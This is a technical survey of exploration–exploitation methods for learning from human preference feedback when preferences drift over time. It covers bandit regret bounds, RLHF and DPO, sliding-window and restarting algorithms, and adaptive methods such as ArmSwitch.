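# Exploration and Exploitation in Learning from Human Feedback When Preferences Drift

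## Testing options and using what is known when people give the feedback

The exploration–exploitation trade-off is the problem of how a learner should divide its choices between the option that looks best so far and options it is still unsure of. Choosing the apparent best is called exploitation, and choosing an option to learn about it is called exploration. The problem arises in clinical trials, online advertising and recommendation. It also arises in training language models such as those behind ChatGPT, where developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers and train the model to produce answers that people prefer.

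Most of the theory assumes that the value of each option is constant, but human preferences may well change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists new information, a changed audience and social influence among the causes. When preferences change, old judgments mislead, and the learner may need to retest an option it rejected long ago.

### Why a learner has to test options

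The simplest formal version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In each of T rounds, a learner chooses one of K options and receives a random reward from it, without seeing what the other options would have given. Regret is the total reward the learner loses relative to a benchmark, here always choosing the option with the highest mean reward. The average regret per round stays constant if regret grows in proportion to T, and shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly.

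A learner that only exploits, called a greedy learner, can get stuck on a worse option. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a small example. Option 1 always gives a reward of 1/2. Option 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, so it is better by 1/4 per round on average. The learner tries each option once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average reward. With probability 1/4, the single trial of option 2 gives 0, and the learner never tries it again because option 1's average stays at 1/2. This happens because feedback is partial, meaning the learner sees only the reward of the option it picks. A greedy learner that saw every option's reward in every round would find the better one.

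A longer trial period at the start does not remove the problem. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of initial trials, there are bandit problems on which greedy regret is proportional to T. The proof uses the case where the best option returns only zeros during the trials and a worse one returns only ones. This becomes very unlikely as the trials lengthen, so the theorem is more about how regret grows over a long run than about the odds of failure in any one deployment. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) reports that with very many options, greedy regret grows more slowly than T, though not at the best possible rate, and that greedy choice did well in simulations. For the ordinary K-option problem, however, *Bandit Social Learning with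 Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a positive probability of failure as typical.

One remedy is to be optimistic about uncertain options, as the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) is. It scores each option by its average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty, and chooses the option with the highest score. With K options and T rounds, a standard margin is √(2 log(2T²K/δ)/n), where n is the number of times the learner has chosen the option and δ is the probability that the bounds fail. If an option scores high only because the learner knows little about it, trying it narrows the margin and its score soon falls. The regret of UCB grows no faster than about √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor. A cruder method, ε-greedy, picks an option at random in a small share of rounds, and its regret bound is of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For ten options and a million rounds, leaving out constants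 and logarithms, the bounds are about 21,500 for ε-greedy and 3,200 for UCB.

Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for a problem in clinical trials, explores more when the learner is less certain which option is best. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each option's mean reward, draws one value from each distribution and chooses the option with the highest draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The learner has tried options 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and option 3 only five times, with two successes. A greedy learner would very likely choose option 1 from then on. Thompson sampling chooses option 1 with probability 0.82 and option 3 with probability 0.18, and almost never chooses option 2. Random exploration would try option 2 as often as option 3, even though option 2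 is almost certainly not the best.

Both methods test less as data accumulate, which makes sense only while rewards stay the same. In the UCB formula above, an abandoned option's score stays fixed because neither its average nor its n changes. If that option improves, the data don't show it, and the learner returns to it only when the favourite's score drops below the abandoned option's. Russo and colleagues therefore advise a learner that faces drift never to stop exploring. They suggest "forgetting" old data, either by using only the most recent observations or by discounting each observation as it ages. In their simulations with drifting success rates, ordinary Thompson sampling became less effective over time, while a discounted version held up reasonably well. But they add that no algorithm is guaranteed to bring the per-round loss to zero in a system that keeps changing.

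### Static and dynamic regret

Once rewards change, the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. Static regret compares the learner with the single option that would have earned most over all T rounds. Dynamic regret compares it with a benchmark that switches to the best option of each round. In symbols, if option k has mean reward μ(k, t) in round t and the learner chooses option c(t), then

static regret = max over k of Σ μ(k, t) − Σ μ(c(t), t),

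dynamic regret = Σ [max over k of μ(k, t)] − Σ μ(c(t), t),

with every sum running over the T rounds.

Suppose option 1 gives a reward of 1 in each of the first T/2 rounds and 0 in each of the remaining T/2, and option 2 does the reverse. A learner that always chooses the same option gets a total reward of T/2. This matches the best fixed option, so its static regret is zero even though it chooses the wrong option half the time. The benchmark that switches to the better option halfway through gets T, so the learner's dynamic regret is T/2. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, use this case to argue for measuring dynamic regret when the feedback consists of comparisons. They measure the regret of choosing a losing option by how far its win rate falls below 50%, so the learner's dynamic regret is T/4, which is still proportional to T.

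Dynamic regret is much harder to keep small. If an adversary can reverse the best option in every round, no learner can avoid regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, so any useful guarantee has to assume a limit on the amount of change.

### From comparisons to a trained model

People find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score each one, so most human feedback on language models comes as pairwise comparisons. In the bandit version of this problem, called the dueling bandit, the learner picks two options each round and sees only which one the rater prefers. A table of probabilities P(a, b), the chance that a rater prefers a to b, replaces the mean rewards. The natural benchmark is the Condorcet winner, an option that wins at least half the time against every other option, though some tables have no such option.

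The Bradley–Terry model reduces that table to one number per option. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a picture of a noisy rater. Response A has a fixed reward r(A), but at the moment of judging the rater perceives r(A) plus a random error, and likewise for B, and prefers whichever sum is larger. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), then

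P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If two options have equal rewards, the model predicts that each will be preferred 50% of the time. A 70% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.85. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction. The model assumes that the options can be ranked consistently by reward. Its standard form also assumes that rewards do not change over time and that all variation in answers comes from the error terms.

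A reward model is a neural network that estimates these rewards for text outside its training data. Developers usually build it by adding a small output layer to a language model so that it returns a single score for a prompt and response. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual loss for one comparison as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Training lowers this loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

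Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts this to work in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model. Finally they adjust the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and unrestricted optimization would exploit its errors, so the objective includes a penalty:

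maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π_ref the model before this step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two models' response probabilities differ, and a larger β keeps them closer. The exact solution to the objective gives each response the probability π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

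Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from that solution and skips the reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula yields a loss that contains only the language model's own probabilities, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) minimizes that loss on the comparisons without any reinforcement learning. The penalty has not gone away. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, it enters implicitly through π_ref. Nor has the assumption of constant rewards: neither standard RLHF nor DPO takes account of when a rater gave a judgment.

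Reinforcement learning generally uses a Markov decision process, which has more structure than a bandit. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. Lambert illustrates a Markov decision process with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target, and the physics of the room determines the transitions. In standard RLHF, the prompt is the state, the entire response is one action, and the response does not determine the next prompt. This leaves a bandit with an enormous number of options and a context, the prompt, that changes from round to round. Conversations over several turns reintroduce transitions.

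Whether a learner can explore depends on how developers collect the comparisons. In offline preference learning, the dataset is fixed, so the learner cannot add missing comparisons. In online preference learning, people (or a stronger model in their place) judge the current model's outputs during training, so the model's choices determine what it learns next.

The KL formula illustrates how quickly those choices can narrow. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, that are equally likely under π_ref, and raters prefer A 70% of the time. With β = 1, the optimal model produces A 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, it produces A about 4,800 times for each B. If the developers then ask raters to compare pairs of independently drawn responses, only about one pair in 2,400 will contain both A and B. If raters came to prefer B, almost no new data would show it.

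### A reversal after 10,000 labels

Suppose a learner has 10,000 comparisons of A and B in which A won 70%, and then the preference flips so that A wins only 30% of new comparisons. If the learner weights all comparisons equally, it will need about 10,000 new ones before its estimate favors B.

A learner that averages all its labels has 7,000 wins for A from the 10,000 labels collected before the change. A now wins only 30% of the time, so after n new labels the learner's estimate of A's win rate is, on average, (7,000 + 0.3n)/(10,000 + n). This falls to 50% at n = 10,000, so the learner favours the wrong response until it has as many labels from after the change as from before it. After 90,000 new labels, the estimate is still 34%.

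If a learner uses a sliding window of the latest 1,000 labels, its estimate crosses 50% after 500 new labels and reaches 30% after 1,000. With discounting, if each new label multiplies the weight of every older one by 0.999, the estimate crosses 50% after about 700 labels. A restart, which discards all old data, is faster than either if the learner knows when to do it.

Using a window makes the estimate noisier because it relies on fewer labels. The standard error of an estimated share p from n independent labels is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true share of 70%, that is about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 labels and 1.4 points with 1,000. This difference matters little when the preference is 70 to 30, but more when the options are close. If raters prefer A 52% of the time and this never changes, an estimate from 1,000 labels puts B ahead about one time in ten, while an estimate from 10,000 labels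 does so about three times in 100,000. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) describe a tension between remembering and forgetting, in addition to the usual one between exploring and exploiting, because using more old data reduces random error but increases the risk of bias.

The two tensions are linked because the figures above count labels comparing A with B, and a learner that has settled on A may collect hardly any. If it compares the two in one round out of a hundred, it takes 50,000 rounds to collect the 500 labels needed for the window. If it gathers no new data on the rejected option, forgetting old data just leaves it more uncertain, which helps only if its rule for choosing options takes uncertainty into account.

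### Measures of change

Guarantees for changing preferences depend on how much the preferences change, which researchers measure in several ways. L is the number of times the rewards or preference probabilities change during the T rounds. S counts only the changes that replace the best option. The variation budget, V, limits the total size of the changes, calculated by adding up the largest change in any option's mean reward (or in any preference probability) from each round to the next. Besbes and colleagues stress that the same V allows very different histories, from a slow drift over the whole period to a few shocks at the beginning.

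A significant shift is the strictest of these notions. It occurs only once every option has incurred large regret over some interval since the last such shift, so that no option is still safe to keep choosing. In Kleine Buening and Saha's version for comparisons, "large" means at least √(K × the interval's length), where K is the number of options. With two options and a 70–30 preference, the losing option incurs regret of 0.2 per round, the gap between its 30% win rate and 50%. Its regret takes about 50 rounds to reach the threshold, so a reversal that lasts only 20 rounds does not count as a significant shift.

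The table applies the measures to four cases. The last is an example that Kleine Buening and Saha use, with three options. One option beats each of the other two 55% of the time throughout. Between those two, one always beats the other, but which one wins alternates over time.

| What happens | L | S | Significant shifts | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flip, from 70% to 30% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| The same move in 10,000 equal steps | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
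| A flip that reverts after 20 rounds | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Two losing options trade places every round | T − 1 | 0 | 0 | T − 1 |

In the last case, a learner could choose the same option throughout and lose nothing, yet L and V are as large as they would be in an environment where no learner could do well. A guarantee in terms of L or V can therefore be far too pessimistic. V is more useful than L when drift is gradual, because V depends on how far the preference moved, while L depends only on the number of steps. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the lowest regret that any learner can guarantee.

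### Drift, noise and a changing model

All of these measures refer to the underlying probabilities, which nobody observes directly. A developer sees only a stream of labels, which can change for reasons other than preference drift.

Rater noise is variation in answers while the underlying preference stays the same. In the Bradley–Terry model, it is the new error a rater makes at each judgment. Collecting more labels averages out this noise but not drift. If half of a dataset dates from a time when A won 70% of comparisons and half from a time when A won 30%, the pooled share is 50%, the same as a steady population of indifferent raters would produce. Son and colleagues write that changes in preferences "appear as label noise" to methods that ignore the date of each label. Telling drift from noise requires dated labels, with enough from each period.

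Changes in the model can also be mistaken for preference drift, which is a change in the probability of preferring one given response to another. The model's responses change during training, so raters in June may be judging different texts from those they judged in January. A new version's win rate over a fixed older model can rise from 50% to 65% even if raters' preferences stay the same. A reward model can also become less accurate because the new responses differ from those in its training data.

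When new raters replace old ones, the preference probabilities can change even if no individual has changed their mind. This is drift for a learner that serves whoever is present, but it confounds claims about how people's preferences develop. Showing raters the same pair of responses again later rules out the model as the cause of a change. Asking the same people also rules out turnover, and repeating some questions within a short interval gives an estimate of how much disagreement is noise.

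## The least a learner must lose when rewards change

No algorithm can follow changing rewards without loss. For options that return a score, theorists know almost exactly how large the unavoidable loss is. Besbes and colleagues proved that for any learner, some history of rewards within the variation budget V makes its expected dynamic regret at least a constant times

(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

as long as V lies between 1/K and T/K. They also found an algorithm that does nearly this well.

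With fixed rewards, the corresponding rate is √(KT). Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) showed in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that no learner can guarantee a lower order. So even a total amount of change that stays constant as T grows, such as V = 1, raises the exponent of T from 1/2 to 2/3. Both results are for the worst case, and a learner may do much better on a particular history.

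### A new best option in every batch

To prove the bound, Besbes and colleagues construct reward histories on which every learner does badly. They divide the T rounds into batches of equal length and, at the start of each batch, pick one option at random to be the good one. The good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2 + ε and 0 otherwise, while every other option gives 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Because the draws are independent, nothing the learner finds out in one batch helps it in the next.

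Their example has 64 rounds in four batches of 16, with a gap ε of 1/4. Each new draw moves the mean rewards by at most 1/4, so the total change over four batches is at most 1, which fits a budget of V = 1. If there are two options and the learner tries each eight times in a batch, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.23, nearly as large as the 0.25 gap it is trying to detect. By the time the learner has a fair idea of which option is good, the next batch begins. A learner that guesses loses 1/8 per round on average, or 8 over the 64 rounds.

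In general, finding an option that is better by ε takes about K/ε² rounds. In a batch of length Δ, a gap of about √(K/Δ) is therefore just too small to find in time. The learner loses about that gap in every round, which makes √(KΔ) per batch and T√(K/Δ) over all T/Δ batches. Shorter batches cost the learner more, but they also use more of the budget, because they need a larger gap and more changes. The total change is about √(K/Δ) · T/Δ, and setting this equal to V gives

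Δ ≈ K^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3).

Putting this Δ into T√(K/Δ) gives the bound.

For two options, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, the construction has about 17 batches of 585 rounds each, with a gap of about 0.06. The hard case is therefore a long series of small, barely visible changes rather than one large reversal. If there are only a few changes, the learner can do better than the bound in V suggests. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, review earlier results in which the rate is about √(K(L + 1)T), where L is the number of changes and L + 1 the number of stretches with fixed rewards. For a single reversal from 70% to 30% in 10,000 rounds, this comes to 200, while the formula in V gives about 430. The formula in L gives the smaller value as long as there are fewer stretches than batches in the worst case, which has about 17 when V = 1.

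The same two rates appear in other problems. *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (2026) proves a lower bound for a seller who sets prices while demand changes. In the simplest case, the bound reduces to √(sT) for s stretches of constant demand and to V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) for a variation budget V.

The bound (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) also implies that regret must grow in proportion to T whenever V does. Suppose V = T/1,000, so mean rewards can move by 0.001 per round on average. With two options, a worst-case batch then lasts about 126 rounds. A longer run adds more batches but doesn't lengthen them, so the regret stays near 0.126 per round. Besbes and colleagues point out that this agrees with earlier work by Slivkins and Upfal, who found regret proportional to T when rewards follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk.

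If human raters' preferences keep drifting at a constant rate, V is proportional to T, and no algorithm can guarantee that average loss will approach zero across all such histories. Halving the rate of drift lowers the per-round bound by only about a fifth.

### How much old data to keep

The rate also follows from calculating the learner's losses. Suppose the learner uses only the latest w rounds. With fixed rewards, a good learner loses about √(Kw) over w rounds because of noise, so over all T/w such stretches it loses about T√(K/w). Stale data add to this loss. A change in rewards distorts the learner's averages until it leaves the window w rounds later, so a total change of V adds a loss of about wV.

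A longer window reduces the first cost and increases the second. The two are equal when w^(3/2) = T√K/V, so the window should be about

w ≈ K^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3),

the same as the batch length in the lower bound. Either cost then comes to (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

With K = 2 and T = 10,000, and ignoring constants, V = 1 gives a window of about 585 rounds and a regret of about the same number, because both formulas reduce to K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) when V = 1. V = 10 gives a window of 126 rounds and a regret of 1,260. Without change, the regret is about 141. A reversal from 70% to 30% uses 0.4 units of the budget V, so V = 1 allows 2.5 such reversals and V = 10 allows 25.

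A window that is too long does more harm than one that is too short, because the loss from stale data grows in proportion to the window length w, while the loss from noise falls only with the square root of w. If V is 1 and the learner uses the shorter window meant for V = 10, the two losses total about 1,390, compared with 1,170 for the right window. If V is 10 and the learner uses the longer window meant for V = 1, they total about 6,400, compared with 2,520. A developer who is unsure how fast preferences change therefore has some reason to err toward a shorter window.

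### Algorithms that forget

Four well-known algorithms put this into practice. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyzes two of them, both variants of UCB, for rewards that stay constant between abrupt changes.

Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, first tries every option once. In each later round, it multiplies the weight of every past observation by a factor γ slightly below 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, it then scores each option by adding a margin of 2√(ξ log n/N) to the option's weighted average reward, where N is the summed weight of that option's observations, n is the sum of N over all options and ξ is a constant above 1/2. It chooses the option with the highest score. When the learner neglects an option, that option's N shrinks and its margin widens until the learner tries it again. With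 γ = 1, the algorithm is ordinary UCB.

Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, takes the plain average of each option's rewards over the latest w rounds and adds a margin of √(ξ log w/N), where N is the number of times the learner chose that option within the window. An option with no observations in the window has an infinite margin, so the learner has to test it again.

Garivier and Moulines bound the number of times the sliding-window learner chooses a given option while another is better. The bound's first main term, of order (T log w)/w, comes from repeated tests of a worse option. The second, wL, comes from the rounds after each change in which the window still holds old data. The best window is therefore about 2√(T log T/L), which gives a bound on wrong choices of order √(LT log T). Discounted UCB has a slightly larger bound, √(LT) · log T, with γ = 1 − √(L/T)/4.

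For 10,000 rounds and two changes, this tuning gives a window of about 430 rounds, or a discount factor of about 0.9965, which halves an observation's weight roughly every 200 rounds. If one of two options is worse by 0.4 and ξ is 1/2, the window learner settles into testing the worse option about 13 times in every 430 rounds, for as long as it runs.

These bounds are weak when preferences drift gradually, because their constants grow with 1/gap², where the gap is the smallest difference in reward between an option and the best one at any time when the option is not the best. If raters move gradually from preferring A to preferring B, the two options are almost equal around the switch. The bound then guarantees almost nothing, even though a wrong choice at that point loses almost no reward.

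Restarted Exp3, from Besbes and colleagues, copes with gradual change. It builds on an algorithm called Exp3, which chooses at random and works as follows:

1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose uniformly at random with a small probability η, and otherwise choose in proportion to the weights.
3. Divide the reward by the probability with which the learner chose that option.
4. Multiply the chosen option's weight by exp(η · x/K), where x is the result of step 3, and leave the other weights alone.

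The division in step 3 corrects for rare choices. If the learner picks an option one time in twenty and the option always gives a reward of 1, the learner records 20 once and 0 nineteen times, which averages to 1. Exp3 keeps static regret to about √(KT log K) for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, even one an adversary fixed in advance. Static regret is the wrong measure when rewards drift, as the earlier example of a reversal at the halfway point showed. But if the rewards change by v during a batch, the best fixed option does at most 2v worse per round than switching to the best option of each round, so the difference is small when the batch is short enough. The algorithm therefore discards its weights and starts again after every batch of about (K log K)^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3) rounds. Its dynamic regret is then at most a constant times (K log K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which matches the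 lower bound except for a factor of (log K)^(1/3).

For K = 2, T = 10,000 and V = 1, this means the learner restarts every 518 rounds and chooses uniformly at random about 4% of the time. With its constants included, the proof guarantees a regret of at most about 2,460, roughly four times the 585 given by the formula without constants.

Besbes and colleagues also simulated the algorithm with two options whose success rates rose and fell in a sine wave, for horizons between 3,000 and 40,000 rounds. With V = 3, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67. The fit was looser when V grew with T. With V proportional to √T, for example, the measured exponent was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83. A finite range of horizons can produce such a gap without contradicting the theorem, but the simulations support the general pattern more than the exact rate.

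Exp3.S, from Auer and colleagues, runs Exp3 without restarts, but after each round it adds a small share of the total weight, e·α/K, to every option's weight. Usually α = 1/T. In plain Exp3, an option that does badly for a long time can end up with a tiny weight and may take just as long to recover. The added share keeps every weight from getting that small, so an option that becomes the best can catch up quickly.

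Auer and colleagues compare the learner with any sequence of options that changes at most S times. If the learner knows S, its regret over T rounds with K options is at most of order √((S + 1)KT log(KT)). A slow drift with a single crossing has S = 1. With two options and 10,000 rounds, the bound for this drift is about 1,760, including its constants.

| Algorithm | How it discounts the past | Order of the bound | What the developer must know |
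|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted UCB | Every observation loses weight each round | √(LT) · log T | T and L |
| Sliding-window UCB | Only the latest w rounds count | √(LT log T) | T and L |
| Restarted Exp3 | Fresh start after each batch | (K log K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | T and V |
| Exp3.S | Every option keeps a minimum weight | √((S + 1)KT log(KT)) | T and S |

The first two rows apply to each option separately and omit the factor that depends on the gap. T is the easiest of these quantities to do without, since the learner can guess a horizon, then double the guess and retune whenever it runs out. L, S and V are harder to do without because they describe future changes, which nobody collecting human judgments knows in advance. Later algorithms try to work without these three.

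The bounds do not show which algorithm works best in practice. Garivier and Moulines ran a simulation with three options over 10,000 rounds. Option 1 succeeded 50% of the time and option 2 succeeded 30% of the time. Option 3 succeeded 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it succeeded 90% of the time. Both forgetting versions of UCB adapted to the changes faster than Exp3.S, although the researchers had tuned all three for this number of rounds and changes. Both also did better than Exp3.S in a second simulation with smooth, periodic drift, which the researchers' theorems do not cover.

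Ordinary UCB detected option 3's improvement very quickly, because that option had trailed by only 0.1 and the learner was still testing it. But after round 5,000 it took a very long time to return to option 1, because option 3 had succeeded 90% of the time for about 2,000 rounds. Ignoring confidence margins and earlier trials, UCB would have to choose option 3 another 8,000 times before its average fell to 50%, and only 5,000 rounds remained. A drop in the favorite option's reward shows up in the data immediately, but a learner that never discards old data responds to it slowly.

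### The price of not rechecking

In the opposite case, where a long-rejected option improves, UCB may take a long time to notice. With fixed rewards and clear gaps between the options, UCB has regret of order log T, much less than √T, because it tests each worse option only about log T times in T rounds. In the version that Garivier and Moulines study, the margin of an untested option grows only with the square root of log t, where t is the number of rounds so far, so tests become very rare.

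Garivier and Moulines proved that a learner that rarely tests rejected options can lose a lot when rewards change. Suppose that the learner would test a rejected option N times in T rounds if nothing changed. If we divide the T rounds into stretches of about T/N rounds each, the learner tests the option only about once per stretch on average. Now suppose that the option becomes the best during one randomly chosen stretch, then returns to its old reward. The learner typically has too few observations to notice in time, so its expected loss is of order T/N. If N is of order log T, the loss is of order T/log T.

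For a million rounds, leaving out constants, log T is about 14 and T/log T is about 72,000. A learner that tested the rejected option about 1,000 times would lose about 1,000 whether or not the option improved. This is the best balance, because Garivier and Moulines show that the regret under fixed rewards multiplied by the regret after such a change is at least a constant times T, so the larger of the two is at least of order √T. Protecting a learner against change therefore requires giving up logarithmic regret when nothing changes.

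The loss is an average over all the stretches in which the improvement could occur, so the result does not depend on unlucky timing. The result applies directly to a system that has almost stopped producing a kind of answer raters later come to like.

Changing rewards cause regret even without noise. In the preprint *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, Zhang (2026) considers noiseless rewards, where a single test reveals an option's current value exactly. The learner still has to repeat the tests because an option can improve between them. Checking all K options every H rounds adds at most KT/H to the regret, and relying on values up to H rounds old adds about HV. The best interval is about √(KT/V) rounds, which gives regret of about √(KVT), and Zhang proves that no learner can guarantee a better rate when V is at least 1. For two options and 10,000 rounds, this rate is about 141 with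 V = 1 and 447 with V = 10, compared with 585 and 1,260 for noisy rewards.

If V is below 1 and the learner knows it, the loss in the noise-free case falls to about V√(KT), plus K for trying each option once. The learner can then permanently drop every option that trails the leader by more than 2V, because those options can never catch up. Dropping them would be unsafe without a reliable limit on V.

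Human judgments have high variance. A yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.25 when raters split evenly, the highest possible value, and 0.21 when they split 70 to 30. When every round is this noisy, Zhang's formula reduces to the rate of Besbes and colleagues, up to a logarithmic factor.

Zhang also works out how much reward a learner must give up on checks to limit its loss from one hidden improvement. The setting favors the learner, because rewards have no noise and it knows the size of the possible improvement in advance. Ignoring constants, with two options, 10,000 rounds and an improvement of 0.5, a learner that may lose at most 10 if nothing changes risks a loss of about 290 if the improvement occurs. If it may lose 50, the loss it risks falls to about 100. No learner can beat this trade-off by more than a constant factor, and a learner achieves it by checking at random times, at a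 rate set by the loss it is allowed if nothing changes.

### Options that share features

All these bounds grow with K, so they are of little use when there are millions of possible responses. One solution is to assume that rewards depend on a limited number of features. In a linear bandit, each option is a list of d numbers, x, and its mean reward is the weighted sum x · θ. The learner knows x but not the weights θ. If the options are responses, the features might be length, politeness and amount of detail. By testing one response, the learner then also learns about others with similar features. When preferences drift, the weights change, and V is now the total length of the changes in θ from round to round.

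Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, proved that every learner's worst-case dynamic regret in this problem is at least of order

d^(2/3) · V^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

As before, the proof divides time into blocks of H rounds and gives each block new weights, each either +√(d/(4H)) or −√(d/(4H)). The weights are so small that the learner cannot work out their signs before the block ends, so it loses about d√H per block, or dT/√H in total. The budget allows blocks as short as (dT/V)^(2/3) rounds, which gives the bound. The bound does not depend on the number of options. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, it is about 2,150, compared with about 1,000 for fixed weights.

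Cheung and colleagues also claimed that a sliding-window algorithm achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, but their proof was wrong. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) reports gaps in the proof, which three later papers had reproduced. Zhao and colleagues found the same flaw, including in an earlier version of their own paper. Cheung and colleagues had bounded the regret from stale data at about wV, as for separate options, but the corrected bound has an extra factor of √(dw). The best window is then shorter, and the bound on total regret rises to d^(7/8) · V^(1/4) · T^(3/4), or about 7,500 in the example. Zhao and colleagues showed that an algorithm that restarts at regular intervals has the same guarantee. The flaw does not affect the lower bound.

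Later work has narrowed the gap. *Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists a method by Wei and Luo with a bound of d · V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which has the optimal dependence on V and T but requires the same set of options in every round. When the options vary between rounds, as responses do between prompts, the best earlier bound it lists grows as T^(3/4). The paper's own algorithms improve on that bound if the total noise is small, but not if every judgment carries a constant amount of noise.

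## Algorithms that are not told how much the rewards will change

The windows and restart schedules above depend on L, S or V, and a wrong guess can greatly increase regret. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (Wang, 2022) points out that misjudging V can leave a restarting algorithm with regret proportional to T.

The learner can't simply measure the change as it goes, because it sees only the rewards of the options it picks. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, show where this causes trouble. If f(t) is the learner's optimistic estimate of the best available reward, its loss in round t is

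[best mean reward − f(t)] + [f(t) − reward received].

The learner knows both quantities in the right-hand bracket, so it can detect when its favorite option gets worse. When a rejected option improves, the left-hand bracket grows without any sign in the data, so the learner has to keep checking rejected options without knowing how many checks it needs.

Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, review early algorithms that do not know S. If the settings of Exp3.S are chosen without knowing S, its regret bound is of order S√T instead of √(ST). Another method treats each possible setting as an option and learns which one earns most, which adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the √(ST) bound. Ignoring K and logarithms, with S = 25 changes of the best option in T = 10,000 rounds, the bound is 500 for a learner that knows S, 1,500 for one that learns its settings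 and 2,500 for Exp3.S with fixed settings.

### Checking rejected options at random times

AdSwitch, by Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019), removed this penalty for any number of options. As *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) describes it, AdSwitch starts with every option in a "good" set and tests them in turn. When the data show with high probability that an option can't be the best, AdSwitch moves it to a "bad" set. It chooses mainly among the good options but checks the bad ones at random times. If it detects a change in rewards, it discards all its data and starts again. Its regret is at most of order √(K(L+1)T), up to logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms had to be given L to reach this rate.

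The checks have to vary in length because detecting an improvement of size ε takes about 1/ε² tests. ArmSwitch, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' modification of AdSwitch, uses ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In each round, for each bad option and each ε, it starts a check of about 1/ε² tests with probability ε√(s/(KT)), where s starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each restart.

With two options, 10,000 rounds and no restart so far, the learner starts a 16-test check for an improvement of 1/4 about once every 570 rounds, and a 256-test check for an improvement of 1/16 about once every 2,260 rounds. If a rejected option becomes better than the favorite by 1/4, the learner loses about 141 in reward while it waits for a check of the right length. If the improvement is only 1/16, the wait is four times as long, but the loss is still about 141.

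ArmSwitch ends a check as soon as the data show that the option is still worse, so each check adds at most about 1/ε to the regret, ignoring constants. If nothing changes, the checks for each value of ε add about 71 to the regret over the whole run.

AdSwitch can restart after changes that don't affect which option is best, such as two inferior options swapping ranks. ArmSwitch restarts only when it has ruled out that any single option has been best throughout the period since the last restart. Its regret is therefore at most of order √(K(S+1)T), up to logarithmic factors, without being given S. With three options and 99 changes in 10,000 rounds, none of which affects which option is best, the rate falls from about 1,730 to 173.

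Because ArmSwitch tolerates many changes between restarts, it can't test options in turn and compare their averages. If two options both give a reward of 1 in even rounds and 0 in odd rounds, a learner that alternates between them will always get 1 from one and 0 from the other. ArmSwitch instead chooses at random among the options under test and compares their rewards over the same stretch of rounds, adjusting for how likely it was to choose each one.

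### Restarting only when no option is safe

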